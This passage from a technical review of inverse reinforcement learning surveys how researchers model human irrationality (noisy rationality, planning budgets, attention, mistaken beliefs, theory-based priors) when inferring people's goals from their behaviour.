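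$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) + \sigma H(\pi)$$

where $\sigma$ sets the weight on entropy. Setting the derivative for each $\pi(a)$ to zero, while keeping the probabilities' sum at one, gives $\log \pi(a) = Q(a)/\sigma$ plus a constant. Taking exponentials gives noisy rationality with $\beta = 1/\sigma$.

At the junction from the earlier examples, turning right is worth 9 and turning left 8. With $\sigma = 1$, always turning right scores 9 + 0 = 9, because its entropy is zero. Tossing a coin scores 8.5 + 0.69 = 9.19. The best policy turns right 73% of the time and scores 8.73 + 0.58 = 9.31.

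The economists' derivation is older. Rawat and Rust trace it to Daniel McFadden's 1973 work on single choices, which Rust extended to sequences of choices in 1987. In this model, each action has a taste shock $\varepsilon(a)$ that the person feels but the observer cannot see. The person takes the action with the highest $Q(a) + \varepsilon(a)$. If the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with scale $\sigma$, the choice probabilities again follow the exponential formula. The woman turns left whenever the café's shock exceeds the restaurant's by more than 1, which happens on 27% of days.

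The two derivations give the same average score as well as the same probabilities. In the economists' model, the average shock to the action the person chooses is $-\sigma \log \pi(a)$. The café is therefore worth 8 + 1.31 = 9.31 to the woman on average when she picks it, and the restaurant is worth 9 + 0.31 = 9.31 on average when she picks that, which matches the score from the maximum-entropy calculation. The bonus for being unpredictable in Ziebart's version corresponds to enjoyment that the observer can't see in the economists' version.

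Rawat and Rust find the economists' version easier to interpret, since it isn't clear why anyone would care about the entropy of their own policy. The difference matters to an assistant, which should steer the woman right every day if her left turns are slips, but should let her go left when she feels like it if they are changes of taste.

The economists' derivation assumes the shocks are independent from one day to the next. Rawat and Rust call this restrictive and say researchers assume it to keep the computation manageable. The assumption would be false for a woman who loses her taste for restaurant food for a whole winter.

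For plans of several steps, both derivations lead to a slightly different model from the one that simply applies the exponential formula to optimal Q-values. The entropy bonus now counts at every later step as well, so the maximum in the Bellman equation gives way to a softer version:

$$V(s) = \sigma \log \sum_a \exp\left(Q(s,a)/\sigma\right)$$

Under this equation, places with more options are worth more. Suppose a left turn leads to a café worth 10 and a right turn leads to a food court with three stalls worth 9.5 each. Ignoring discounting, and with $\sigma = 1$, the food court has a soft value of 9.5 + log 3 = 10.6, so the model predicts that people turn right 65% of the time, although the café is the best single choice. Maximum-entropy planners can therefore fail Skalse and Abate's condition. A maximum-entropy observer is guaranteed to rank policies correctly only if it makes no error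 other than a wrong $\sigma$.

### Repeated mistakes

Shah told Filan that noisy rationality gives a weird account of bad habits. On that account, the person tosses a coin each time they reach the same situation, and it always happens to land on the bad action. Filan added that an observer would actually infer that the person prefers the action, as with the short-sighted woman's left turns.

Watching the person in more situations may not correct this. Shah gave the example of someone who eats cake, which an observer could misread as not caring about a long life. Filan objected that the observer would also see the person put on a seatbelt. Shah replied that an observer who assumes both choices are deliberate still won't conclude that the person wants a long life, and may instead conclude that they object to dying in violent accidents but don't mind dying of whatever cake causes. The observer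 can always explain a mistake as a preference by drawing another such distinction. Filan also pointed out that people can care about their health and still enjoy some cake, and the observer has to allow for that too.

Christiano drew a broader conclusion in his 2015 Arbital essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He considered a plan for controlling AI in which the system infers users' preferences from what they say and do, perhaps asking questions along the way, and then tries to improve the world by those preferences. He liked that researchers could start building and testing such systems at once. The "easy" version of the problem grants the machine unlimited computing power and unlimited data on human behaviour. That is enough to copy a person, but the hard part, according to Christiano, is finding a policy better than the person's. If the machine can't tell mistakes from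 goals, nobody can rely on it to do better than the person.

Noisy rationality solves part of this problem. An assistant that assumes noisy rationality can treat the woman's 27 left turns in 100 lunches as slips and turn right every time, which improves on her choices if the left turns really are slips. But it can't improve on the choices of someone who turns left every time, and the mistakes people most need help with may be the ones they make consistently.

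### What a wrong model costs

Measuring this cost requires knowing what the demonstrator really wants, and nobody can look up a person's true reward function. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, therefore used simulated people, and made them irrational by altering one part of the Bellman equation at a time:

| Part altered | Simulated biases |
|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | Noisy rationality |
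| Transition probabilities | Illusion of control; optimism or pessimism |
| Reward | Loss aversion, with less sensitivity to large amounts |
| Sum of rewards over time | Caring mostly about the best moment |
| Discounting | Heavier discounting; looking only a few steps ahead; hyperbolic discounting |

Except in a driving simulation, the observer used exact Bayesian inference over a short list of possible rewards, so its errors came from the behaviour or from its model of the person, not from approximations in the calculation. Chan and colleagues scored the observer by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward, so lower scores are better.

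They first told the observer exactly which bias it was watching. In 20 random environments with 64 possible rewards each, irrational people often revealed more about what they wanted than perfect planners did. With 30 observed steps, this happened for at least one strength of every bias except loss aversion, though many other strengths made inference worse. In a small gridworld, a perfect planner always walked round a hole to reach the larger of two rewards, whether the smaller one was worth 1 or nothing. A planner that looked only five steps ahead went to the smaller reward if it was worth 1, so the observer could infer that reward's value from the route.

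The result was the same in the driving simulation, where the observer could only approximate this inference from samples. The driver had one of four possible reward functions and had to merge into traffic. Guessing uniformly among the four gives a log loss of 1.386. After watching a driver who planned seven steps ahead, the observer had a loss of 1.383, so it had learned almost nothing. Its loss was 0.690 after watching a driver who planned three steps ahead. The far-sighted driver merged similarly under all four rewards, while the short-sighted one drove off the road to overtake if its reward gave enough weight to speed.

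Chan and colleagues also prove that there are environments of any size in which perfect planning reveals nothing about the reward and some irrational planner reveals it completely. They admit that this irrational planner is contrived, but they prove the same for noisy rationality in problems with one state, two actions and any number of possible rewards. If turning right is always better, a perfect planner always turns right, whether the advantage is 1 or 5. A noisily rational planner with $\beta = 1$ turns right 73% of the time when the advantage is 1 and 99% of the time when it is 5. The proof assumes that the observer knows the whole policy, so an observer who has seen only a few choices would learn less.

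The gains disappear if the observer has the wrong model. When it assumed noisy rationality with $\beta = 10$ for people with other biases, its conclusions could be worse than if it had kept its prior. The high $\beta$ is partly responsible for these poor results, because log loss heavily penalises confident errors. At $\beta = 0$ the observer keeps its prior, so a low enough $\beta$ would have avoided the worst results, but the observer would have learned little.

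An observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength often did much better than one who assumed noisy rationality. Even an observer who confused heavy discounting with a short planning horizon, two kinds of short-sightedness, did better than one who assumed random noise. This is strong evidence against assuming noisy rationality when the observer knows roughly which bias to expect. But the assumption is mainly defended for observers who don't know this, and Chan and colleagues did not test how well such observers would do by guessing a bias.

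### From errors in the model to errors in the reward

Every model of a person is somewhat wrong, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove a discouraging result and an encouraging one. They measure model error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two policies give every action the same probability and grows as the policies differ more. They measure reward error by the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters.

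The discouraging theorem applies to environments with continuous actions, such as steering angles. For any assumed model, any set of demonstrations and any tolerance, however small, there is a possible demonstrator whose policy stays within that tolerance of the model's in every state, but whose reward the observer infers with a squared error more than half the largest possible. Each recorded action is the one this demonstrator was most likely to take, so the error doesn't depend on unusual demonstrations. The proof gives the demonstrator a sharp preference for the recorded actions, over ranges so narrow that the policy as a whole barely changes. Hong and colleagues think such a person is unlikely to exist.

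The encouraging theorem puts a limit on the average error in the reward:

$$\text{expected squared reward error} \le \frac{2}{c} \times \text{average divergence over the states visited}$$

Halving the error in the model halves this limit. The theorem requires that only one setting of the reward parameters fits the demonstrations best. It also requires both the true and the assumed policy to be strongly log-concave in those parameters, and $c$ measures how strongly. Roughly, if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action more attractive again. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate got better. Hong and colleagues found that even a simple navigation problem can violate log-concavity.

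They also derive limits for two specific biases, wrong beliefs about transitions and a wrong discount factor. These limits can be too loose to be useful. For example, if there are five actions, rewards are at most 1, and the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.89 when it is actually 0.9, the limit on the divergence is about 9. A model that picks among the actions at random never has a divergence above 1.6.

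Hong and colleagues' experiments were more reassuring than their formulas. In gridworlds, simulated people either underestimated their chance of slipping or discounted the future too heavily, and the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the error in the observer's model of them. The researchers also recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The observer's estimate of the pad's location improved steadily as its model of the players improved.

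However, the observer's model improved because the researchers mixed in more and more of the players' own policy, which they had estimated by imitation learning. Real research doesn't improve models this steadily. A model that adds the right discount rate but keeps a wrong assumption about gravity could still put the pad in the wrong place. The pad's location was also the only unknown, and the theorem's requirement of a unique best answer is easier to meet for one number than for a whole reward function.

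Skalse and Abate criticise this requirement because in most real cases many rewards fit the behaviour equally well. They also object to measuring errors by squared distance. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 puts it far from the original, even though the best behaviour stays the same. A tiny reward and its negative are close together, but they favour opposite behaviour. Their own measure runs from 0 to 1, and is 0 only if two rewards rank all policies in the same order. At 0.5, the rewards have almost nothing in common.

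They prove that, by this measure, no model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward can guarantee a small error in the reward, however small the error in the policy. For example, if someone turns right 50.5% of the time but the observer's data show 49.5%, the observer infers the opposite preference. This hardly matters if the person is nearly indifferent, but a person who cares a great deal and chooses very noisily would produce the same figures.

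Their results on discounting are more surprising. In 2023 they expected a nearly correct discount factor to give a nearly correct reward. A year later they proved that the error in the reward can exceed any level below 0.5, however close the assumed factor is to the true one. This holds wherever actions affect what happens next, for perfect planning, noisy rationality and maximum-entropy planning.

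For example, suppose the woman's discount factor is 0.9 and the observer assumes 0.89. The inferred reward could include a bonus of 8,900 for stepping into the empty street and a penalty of 10,000 for leaving it one step later. At 0.89 the two cancel, so this reward fits her behaviour as well as a sensible one does. At the correct 0.9 they add up to 8,900 − 9,000 = −100, so a program that plans with 0.9 will never take her to the restaurant.

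The same thing can happen with transition probabilities if rewards depend on where a step ends. If the observer thinks a step succeeds half the time, a bonus of 1,000 for success and a penalty of 1,000 for slipping cancel out. If the true chance is 51%, the step has an expected gain of 20, which is larger than the reward for any lunch.

These examples need large rewards that cancel, which an observer could rule out by allowing only small or simple rewards. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the rewards might help, but the restriction must not exclude what the person wants. This explains much of the disagreement with Hong and colleagues, who rule out such cases by assuming a unique best reward. The theorems are therefore a reason for caution when inferring an unrestricted reward function, but less so when estimating a few numbers. They also aren't specific to noisy rationality. Another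 model that discounts exponentially would have the same problem with the discount factor, and Skalse and Abate leave open whether hyperbolic discounting has a similar one.

### Adding habits to the model

Noisy rationality treats each choice as independent of earlier ones, as in the example of the walk to work, but real people tend to do the same thing in the same situation. To allow for this, Laidlaw and Dragan keep the exponential formula but apply it to whole policies:

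$$p(\pi) \propto \exp\left(\beta J(\pi)\right)$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the expected total discounted reward from following policy $\pi$. Under the Boltzmann policy distribution, a person settles on one policy and sticks to it, and policies with higher $J(\pi)$ are more likely. The observer uses the distribution as a prior and updates it with Bayes' rule after each action.

To see the effect, suppose the woman at the junction has only three possible policies: always right (worth 9), always left (worth 8) and tossing a coin (worth 8.5). With $\beta = 1$, the two models predict her next lunch as follows:

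| Left turns so far | Chance of left: noisy rationality | Chance of left: policy distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 34% |
| 1 | 27% | 77% |
| 4 | 27% | 95% |

The real distribution covers every possible policy, which makes it hard to compute. Laidlaw and Dragan approximate it with a neural network that takes in a state and a list of random numbers. Each list corresponds to a different policy, and training rewards the network for producing policies that are varied and, on average, good. In one gridworld, one of the numbers came to control which way the agent walked round an obstacle. Training needs no human data if the reward is known. The observer then works out which lists of numbers fit a real person's actions.

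They tested the method on Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. Within an episode of less than three minutes, it predicted real people's actions far better than noisy rationality did, and about as well as a model trained to imitate much more human play. This is good evidence that much of the formula's error comes from treating each choice as independent, and that an observer can correct this without knowing which biases people have.

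Laidlaw and Dragan gave their observer the reward, and only say they hope the model will also help to infer it. A small calculation suggests that it could. Suppose the observer doesn't know whether the woman prefers the restaurant by 1 or the café by 1. One left turn makes the café 2.7 times as likely as the restaurant to be her favourite. Under noisy rationality, each further left turn multiplies the odds by 2.7, and after ten they are 22,000 to 1. Under a policy distribution that assumes she always turns the same way, they stay at 2.7 to 1, because the observer already expected the other nine turns after seeing the first. But short-sightedness affects choices at many junctions. If the model treats the habit at each junction as separate, left turns at ten different junctions will again produce odds of 22,000 to 1 for the café, which is the wrong answer.

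Other researchers have kept the formula but made $\beta$ more flexible. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, lets it vary with the state, so the model can describe a person who is reliable on familiar streets and erratic elsewhere. The model still can't represent someone who reliably chooses the worse option unless $\beta$ becomes negative.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives each feature of a task its own $\beta$. Someone teaching a robot arm to carry coffee may keep the cup well away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it passes to a person. With a single $\beta$, the robot could infer that they don't mind coffee near people. The paper's robot instead uses the variation in the demonstrations to detect which features the teacher neglected, and discards what it had inferred about those features. It then asks the teacher to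 choose between pairs of movements that differ in them, and explains what to look at. In simulations with few questions, discarding the doubtful inferences improved on a standard method of choosing questions by up to 30.8%. In a study with real users, this step and the explanations each made the inferred reward more accurate.

By asking questions, the robot can get information that the demonstrations lack, which it can't do just by assuming noisy rationality. But it has to notice that something is missing before it can ask. For example, a teacher who always holds the cup too close to people by the same amount might look like someone who wants it there.

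## The case for learning only part of the model

The robot learning to carry coffee could tell a teacher's misjudged distance from a real preference if it already knew something about how people misjudge distances. Suppose it knows that a person who misjudges gaps is off by about the same amount each time. The right gap between cup and laptop is 20 centimetres and the teacher leaves 12, so the teacher's error is 8 centimetres. If the teacher also leaves 12 when passing a person, the intended gap was probably 20 there too. The robot has assumed the form of the teacher's planner and learned one number in it, the size of the error.

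Learning only part of the model is the "middle ground" that Shah and colleagues called for, in which the observer fixes the parts of the planner that psychology supports and learns the rest from data. This makes better use of scarce demonstrations. Cognitive scientists already have good evidence that people think only so far ahead and notice only part of a busy scene, so making a neural network relearn this from one person's behaviour wastes demonstrations. People often differ in only a small part of the planner, such as how many steps ahead they look.

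*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) generalizes this idea. It describes a planner by a list of settings, including the reward, the discount factor and any mistaken beliefs, and lets the observer choose which to fix and which to learn. Standard inverse reinforcement learning fixes everything except the reward, so it leaves out much of what someone might want to know about a doctor, such as how aggressively the doctor treats patients. Jarrett and colleagues note that the only attempt that came close to learning every setting, which used differentiable planners, needed several environments and produced a model that nobody can interpret.

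### How long someone thinks

One of the smallest things an observer can learn about a planner is when it stops. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, assume that each person runs a known planning algorithm but cuts it short after some number of steps $b$, the person's budget. The budget can change from one decision to the next, so the observer learns a distribution $p_i(b)$ for each person or group $i$:

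$$P_i(a|s) = \sum_b p_i(b)\,\pi(a|s;r,b)$$

Here $\pi(a|s;r,b)$ is the policy the algorithm has reached after $b$ steps. Training fits the reward $r$ and the distributions $p_i$ to maximize the probability of the observed actions.

In the corridor with a reward of 0.7 in cell 1 and 1 in cell 5, a planner starting in cell 2 goes left after three iterations and right after four or more. If someone with those rewards went left on six days out of ten, and their choices were not noisy, their planning budget was too small to reach cell 5 on those six days.

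An anytime algorithm has a usable answer at every stage, so trying every budget takes no more computation than trying the largest one. Value iteration is an anytime algorithm because a run of ten sweeps also produces the plans of people who stop after one sweep, two sweeps and so on.

Jacob and colleagues use two mazes to explain why noise is a poor substitute for a planning budget. In the first, an orange star and a blue star are both easy to find, and the agent prefers the orange one. In the second, the best route to the orange star is no longer than before, but finding it takes more searching, so the agent settles for the blue star. A noisy-rationality model predicts the same choice in both mazes because its predictions depend only on the routes' values. An observer who had inferred the agent's budget could give it a hint at the first turn.

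Jacob and colleagues first tested the method on simulated agents in a maze with five exits, each worth a different amount. Each agent had a budget of 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves to look ahead, and headed for the most promising place it could reach, judged by a rule that the observer also knew. The observer had to infer the budgets and the five rewards. It recovered the budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for noisy rationality and 16% for a model that always looked 20 moves ahead. Picking one of the four directions at random would get 25%. They attribute the remaining errors to inaccuracies in the inferred rewards, even though the observer had the right algorithm and nearly perfect budgets.

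The first human data came from a game in which a speaker sees three colours and describes one of them so that a listener can pick it out. A speaker who doesn't think about the listener just names the colour, but one who does may avoid "purple" if two of the colours are purple. Suppose a listener who takes words literally would pick the right colour 50% of the time on hearing "purple" and 80% of the time on hearing "blue". The model's speaker chooses words in proportion to these chances, so it says "blue" 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5) = 62% of the time. A more sophisticated listener takes into account how this speaker chooses words, and a still more sophisticated speaker takes that listener into account. The budget is the number of rounds of such reasoning.

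Across 46,994 rounds in 948 games, the inferred budgets were plausible. The least successful players fitted the model of a speaker who never thinks about the listener, while better players were a mixture. But the budgets hardly helped the observer guess which colour a speaker meant. When players were grouped by skill, the model with budgets was 84.0% accurate, compared with 83.9% for a model with adjustable noise and 83.3% for a purely literal listener. When rounds were grouped by difficulty, the model with budgets was slightly less accurate than the one with adjustable noise, at 82.7% against 83.5%.

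The results for chess were similar. The planning algorithm was Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations one position at a time and concentrates on promising moves. Jacob and colleagues trained a network on about 6 million human moves to evaluate positions, then fitted the budgets to about 75,000 moves. The inferred budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed per move. The model predicted 44.2% of moves, compared with 43.6% with a fixed budget and 42.1% for imitation without search.

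This is good evidence that the budgets measure how hard people think, but much weaker evidence that they help to infer goals. In chess, the goal was already known. In the colour game, the observer had to work out what someone meant, but ignoring the budget barely made the inferences worse.

### What someone notices

A driver can plan perfectly and still crash because of something they never saw. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model people who plan well, but for a simplified version of the scene. The simplification is a set $C$ of the objects the person notices, and $\pi_C$ is the best policy for a world that contains only those objects. The fixed structure comes from earlier research on how people simplify a task when planning, which holds that they weigh how useful a simplification is against how much it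 asks them to keep in mind:

$$\text{VOR}(s,C) = V(s,\pi_C) - |C|$$

VOR stands for "value of representation". The first term is how well the simplified plan does in the real scene, and $|C|$ is the number of objects noticed. Banerjee and colleagues add biases, such as a habit of overlooking ice:

$$P_\lambda(C|s) \propto \exp\left(\text{VOR}(s,C) + \sum_i \lambda_i\,\phi_i(s,C)\right)$$

The observer only has to learn the weights $\lambda_i$. Each $\phi_i$ counts something in the simplified scene, such as patches of ice, and $\lambda_i$ is the person's bias towards noticing it. A negative $\lambda_i$ means they tend to overlook it.

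They give the example of a driver overtaking on a highway, with one car ahead, another in the passing lane and a third parked by the road. With some invented values for the plans:

| What the driver notices | Value of the plan | Objects | VOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead | 40 | 1 | 39 |
| Car ahead, car in passing lane | 90 | 2 | 88 |
| All three cars | 90 | 3 | 87 |

An unbiased driver ignores the parked car 73% of the time, because noticing it has a penalty of 1 and no benefit. A bias of +2 towards parked cars raises the bottom row to 89, and the driver now notices all three cars 73% of the time.

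The observer never sees what the driver notices. It therefore adds up the probability of the whole drive $\zeta$ over every possible simplification, and looks for the weights that make this total largest:

$$P(\zeta|\lambda) = \sum_C P_\lambda(C|s_1)\prod_t \pi_C(a_t|s_t)$$

Banerjee and colleagues tested this on a small grid where the driver earns 100 for reaching a goal, loses 10 for hitting a cone and loses 100 for hitting a parked car. Ice has no reward, but the car slips sideways on it with probability 0.4. They simulated 1,000 drivers with random biases about ice, cones and parked cars, and gave the observer 125 drives by each driver, five in each of 25 layouts. The observer recovered the biases about ice and cones well and the bias about parked cars less well.

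Biases about the most dangerous objects are the hardest to measure, because the danger usually overrides them. In the overtaking example, a driver with a bias of −20 against the car in the passing lane still notices it, since noticing it leaves the total at 68, far above 39. A driver with a bias of −5 also notices it and drives identically, so no number of drives like this one would distinguish the two.

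Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can't always reproduce a biased person's behaviour by treating the bias as a preference. Looking for a case where it fails, Banerjee and colleagues simulated 100 drives by someone who tended to overlook ice and notice cones. They gave the standard method the true rewards for the goal, the cones and the parked cars. They also let it fit a bonus for driving on ice, a separate bonus for ice between cones, the discount factor and two kinds of random noise. The simulated driver crossed two patches of ice between cones about equally often. The best-fitting standard model mostly crossed the first and avoided the second, and it sometimes failed to reach the goal at all. A bonus can make a planner choose ice more often, but its plans still account for ice being slippery. This single case doesn't show how often the problem arises.

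They then moved to a realistic simulator, using ten traffic scenes from a public dataset by the self-driving company Waymo. Computing a new plan for every simplification would have been slow, so they took one network that already drove well and hid every vehicle but one from it. The network drove almost normally when shown only the car it had to pass, but drove straight on and crashed when shown only a car behind it. The three biases in this test concerned how far a vehicle was from straight ahead, how its direction differed from the driver's, and whether it was getting closer.

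The observer reliably recovered the biases of 215 simulated drivers from 80 nine-second drives each, a total of 12 minutes per driver. Banerjee and colleagues also varied the amount of data from 1.5 to 75 minutes, and the estimates stopped improving at about 12 minutes.

Twelve minutes is very little data, but it is a best case. The observed drivers were all simulated with the same model that the observer used to interpret them, although the other cars followed paths that people had really driven. The observer also knew the simulated drivers' rewards and which three biases to look for. Each simulated driver chose what to notice only once, at the start, whereas a real driver who misses a car at first may see it two seconds later.

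### What someone believes

An observer can learn a good deal more by letting the demonstrator be wrong about how the whole environment works. Reddy, Dragan and Levine, in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), assume that people plan almost optimally, but with a mistaken idea of what their actions do. They write $T_\phi$ for the transition probabilities the person believes in, and fit these to the person's behaviour on several tasks whose rewards $R_i$ the observer knows. The values that drive the behaviour in task $i$ then satisfy

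$$Q_i(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T_\phi(s'|s,a)\left[R_i(s,a,s') + \gamma V_i(s')\right]$$

where $V_i$ is the soft value from maximum-entropy planning. A neural network represents each $Q_i$. Training penalises the network for giving the observed actions a low probability, and also for any gap between the two sides of this equation. All the tasks share one set of beliefs, so the beliefs have to make sense of the person's behaviour in every task at once.

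Like Shah and colleagues' Algorithm 1, Reddy and colleagues' method starts from known rewards, but it learns only the demonstrator's beliefs. Reddy and colleagues say that their method could in principle work without known rewards, but that in practice the right beliefs are then usually too hard to find.

Learning what a demonstrator believes his actions do also requires more than one task. Imagine a player who presses "left" although the target is on the right. He may think the buttons are reversed, or he may believe that "left" always takes him straight to the target, wherever it is. If the target moves to the left and he now presses "right", the second explanation fails. Reddy and colleagues also suggest allowing only beliefs that one action has the effect of another, as with reversed buttons.

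They tested both remedies on a 7×7 grid, using simulated users with scrambled controls and 1,000 demonstrations for each target. The estimates improved with more targets, and they were much better when the controls were scrambled the same way everywhere than when "left" meant different things in different places. The second remedy helped when the scrambling was the same everywhere and had mixed effects when it varied. In another simulation, the user steered as though objects had no inertia, a mistake people make about real projectiles, and the fitted beliefs also left out inertia.

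Another simulation also inferred rewards. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning failed under the assumption that the user understood the controls, but it learned accurate rewards when given the user's mistaken beliefs about them. Learning the beliefs and rewards together did better than acting at random but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

The study with real people used Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game in which players tend to misjudge gravity. Nine landing sites served as nine tasks. Twelve people each played 45 rounds alone and 45 with help, half of them in each order or close to it, and the rounds alone provided five demonstrations per site. For the helped rounds, the program took the player's button press, used the learned beliefs to work out where the player expected the craft to go, and fired whichever engine would take it there under the real physics:

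$$a = \arg\min_{a'} D_{\text{KL}}\left(T_\phi(\cdot|s,a_h)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot|s,a')\right)$$

Here $a_h$ is the player's action and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The program didn't need information about which site the player was aiming for.

The game described by the fitted beliefs was slower and had weaker forces than the real one. With help, the players landed successfully far more often and crashed far less. Their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. They also switched between actions more often, going from 18 actions a minute to 84.

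This is the strongest human evidence for any of the methods in this section, because a model fitted to people's mistakes helped them do what they were trying to do. But it doesn't prove that the players believed the game was slow. The help reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which would probably make the game easier for anyone, even a player with accurate beliefs and slow reactions. Reddy and colleagues point out that nobody can observe a player's true beliefs directly, and that people who know the physics perfectly might still plan with a simpler version because the real one is too much to compute.

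There was also little to learn, because the game's physics depended on only seven numbers. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* reports that one of them, the game speed, mattered far more than the other six. Reddy and colleagues say that a belief model with many more numbers would need better ways of ruling out wrong answers.

### One mistake, three explanations

The first three methods would give different explanations for why a driver went over a patch of ice. Under an inference budget, the driver didn't think far enough ahead to see where a skid would end. Under attention-aware planning, they didn't notice the ice. Under learned beliefs, they saw the ice but thought the tires would grip. An assistant should warn the driver earlier in the first case, point out the ice in the second, and tell them it is slippery in the third.

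Each method can find only the kinds of mistake that the part it learns can represent. If the observer assumes the driver's beliefs are true and learns only attention, it will mistake a driver who is wrong about ice for one who overlooks it. The objection to choosing a single formula therefore still partly applies. The observer no longer has to know the size of the bias, but still has to know which part of the planner it is in.

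More varied data can help show what the demonstrator believed. For example, a driver who slows down before an icy patch and then skids has evidently noticed the ice. Someone could also learn two parts of the model at once, but this would take more demonstrations, and the failed attempt to learn beliefs and rewards together suggests that it quickly gets difficult.

### Starting a network from a theory

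The observer could instead start from a theory of human choice and let a neural network depart from it. Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) did this for choices between gambles in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*. They started from BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), which compares the average payoffs of two gambles, then adds the results of imagined draws from each. Some of these draws reflect biases that people seem to have, such as assuming the worst outcome or treating all outcomes as equally likely.

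The method has three steps:

1. Generate a very large number of gambles and compute what BEAST predicts people would choose.
2. Train a network to reproduce these predictions.
3. Continue training on a small set of real human choices, with small steps so that the network doesn't forget the theory.

Shah and colleagues' Algorithm 2 also begins with simulated data, but its simulated people plan optimally, while those in Bourgin and colleagues' data already make human-like mistakes. Bourgin and colleagues mention adding a penalty for moving away from the starting weights, a refinement Filan later suggested to Shah.

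They tested the network on data from two competitions to predict human choices, using about 100,000 simulated gambles for the first and 85,000 for the second. The table gives the typical error in the predicted share of people choosing a gamble, as the square root of the mean squared error:

| Model | 2015 competition | 2018 competition |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on human choices only | 27 points | not reported |
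| BEAST | 10 points | 8.4 points |
| Competition winner | 9.4 points | 7.5 points |
| Network started from BEAST | 7.3 points | 6.9 points |

With this little data, a plain network was useless, but the same kind of network was the best model when it started from a theory.

To find out how long the advantage lasts as training data grows, Bourgin and colleagues collected a much larger dataset, choices13k, with 242,879 judgments by online workers on 13,006 pairs of gambles. With 1% of the training data, or about 100 pairs, the typical error was 13 points for the network started from BEAST and 20 for one started at random. With about 400 pairs, the network started from BEAST already did better than a random forest, a standard machine-learning method, trained on the full set of about 10,400. The gap between the two networks shrank steadily as pairs were added, and with the full training set both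 had an error of 9.7 points.

### When freer models overtake the formulas

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, used 9,831 of these problems to ask how much theory to keep. They trained a series of networks, each with fewer restrictions, on up to about 9,000 problems and tested them on about 1,000 others. A gamble has payoffs $x_i$ with probabilities $p_i$:

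| What the network learns | Value of a gamble | Problems where it predicts the majority's choice |
|---|---|---|
| How people value amounts | $\sum_i u(x_i)\,p_i$ | 81.41% |
| How people value amounts and weigh probabilities | $\sum_i u(x_i)\,w(p_i)$ | 82.33% |
| Any rule that uses both gambles at once | no fixed form | 84.81% |

The middle row has the structure of prospect theory, but the network learns the curves $u$ and $w$ from data. With only a few hundred problems, as in earlier experiments, the learned curves predicted less well than researchers' own formulas. The learned curve for amounts overtook every classic formula of its type after about a quarter of the data, or somewhat over 2,000 problems. In the prospect-theory version, the learned curves needed about a fifth of the data, a little under 2,000 problems, to do the same. They were shaped much like the formulas, though they exaggerated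 small probabilities less. BEAST predicted best on small datasets, but the unrestricted network overtook it as the data grew.

Much of the improvement came from letting the value of one gamble depend on the other. This is a concern for reward inference, because noisy rationality and prospect theory both assign an option the same value regardless of the alternative. If the woman at the junction values the café more when the alternative is risky, an observer who assumes a fixed value will infer different rewards for the same café at different junctions.

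An unrestricted network is hard to interpret, so Peterson and colleagues built a model in which a network mixes two curves for amounts and two for probabilities, with the mixture depending on the problem. One of the learned curves for amounts treated gains and losses alike, and the other was loss-averse. One curve for probabilities was accurate, and the other exaggerated small chances. This model predicted the majority's choice in 84.15% of problems and needed less data than the unrestricted network. After some further training on each person, it also predicted individuals slightly better than prospect theory did. This strongly supports learning only part of the model, because nearly all the benefit of the unrestricted network came from learning when people use which familiar formula.

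### Theory with plenty of data

These results might suggest that theory helps only when datasets are small. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes the 2018 competition, in which models learned from 210 problems and predicted another 60. Only one of the 20 entries used no behavioural theory, and it came 16th. The winner gave BEAST's predictions and features based on its parts to a machine-learning algorithm. Its predictions were about as accurate as averaging the choices of 24 people.

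The winning approach still worked well when data were plentiful. The journal version, *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (2025), reports tests on two large datasets, where the approach beat both dozens of behavioural models and neural networks trained on extensive data. It also predicted choices in new experimental settings better than extrapolating from earlier experiments did. So a theory can still improve predictions even when an unconstrained network outperforms the theory alone.

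The choice of theory still matters. On gambles where people got no feedback, Plonsky and colleagues found that adding BEAST's predictions to a simple machine-learning algorithm made it about as accurate as averaging 17 people's choices. Adding prospect theory's predictions instead made it only as accurate as averaging the choices of fewer than eight people. But *Beyond analytic bounds* describes a comparison of 58 published models on another large dataset in which a version of prospect theory came out best. An observer who wants to hold fixed the structure that psychology supports therefore has to choose among several theories.

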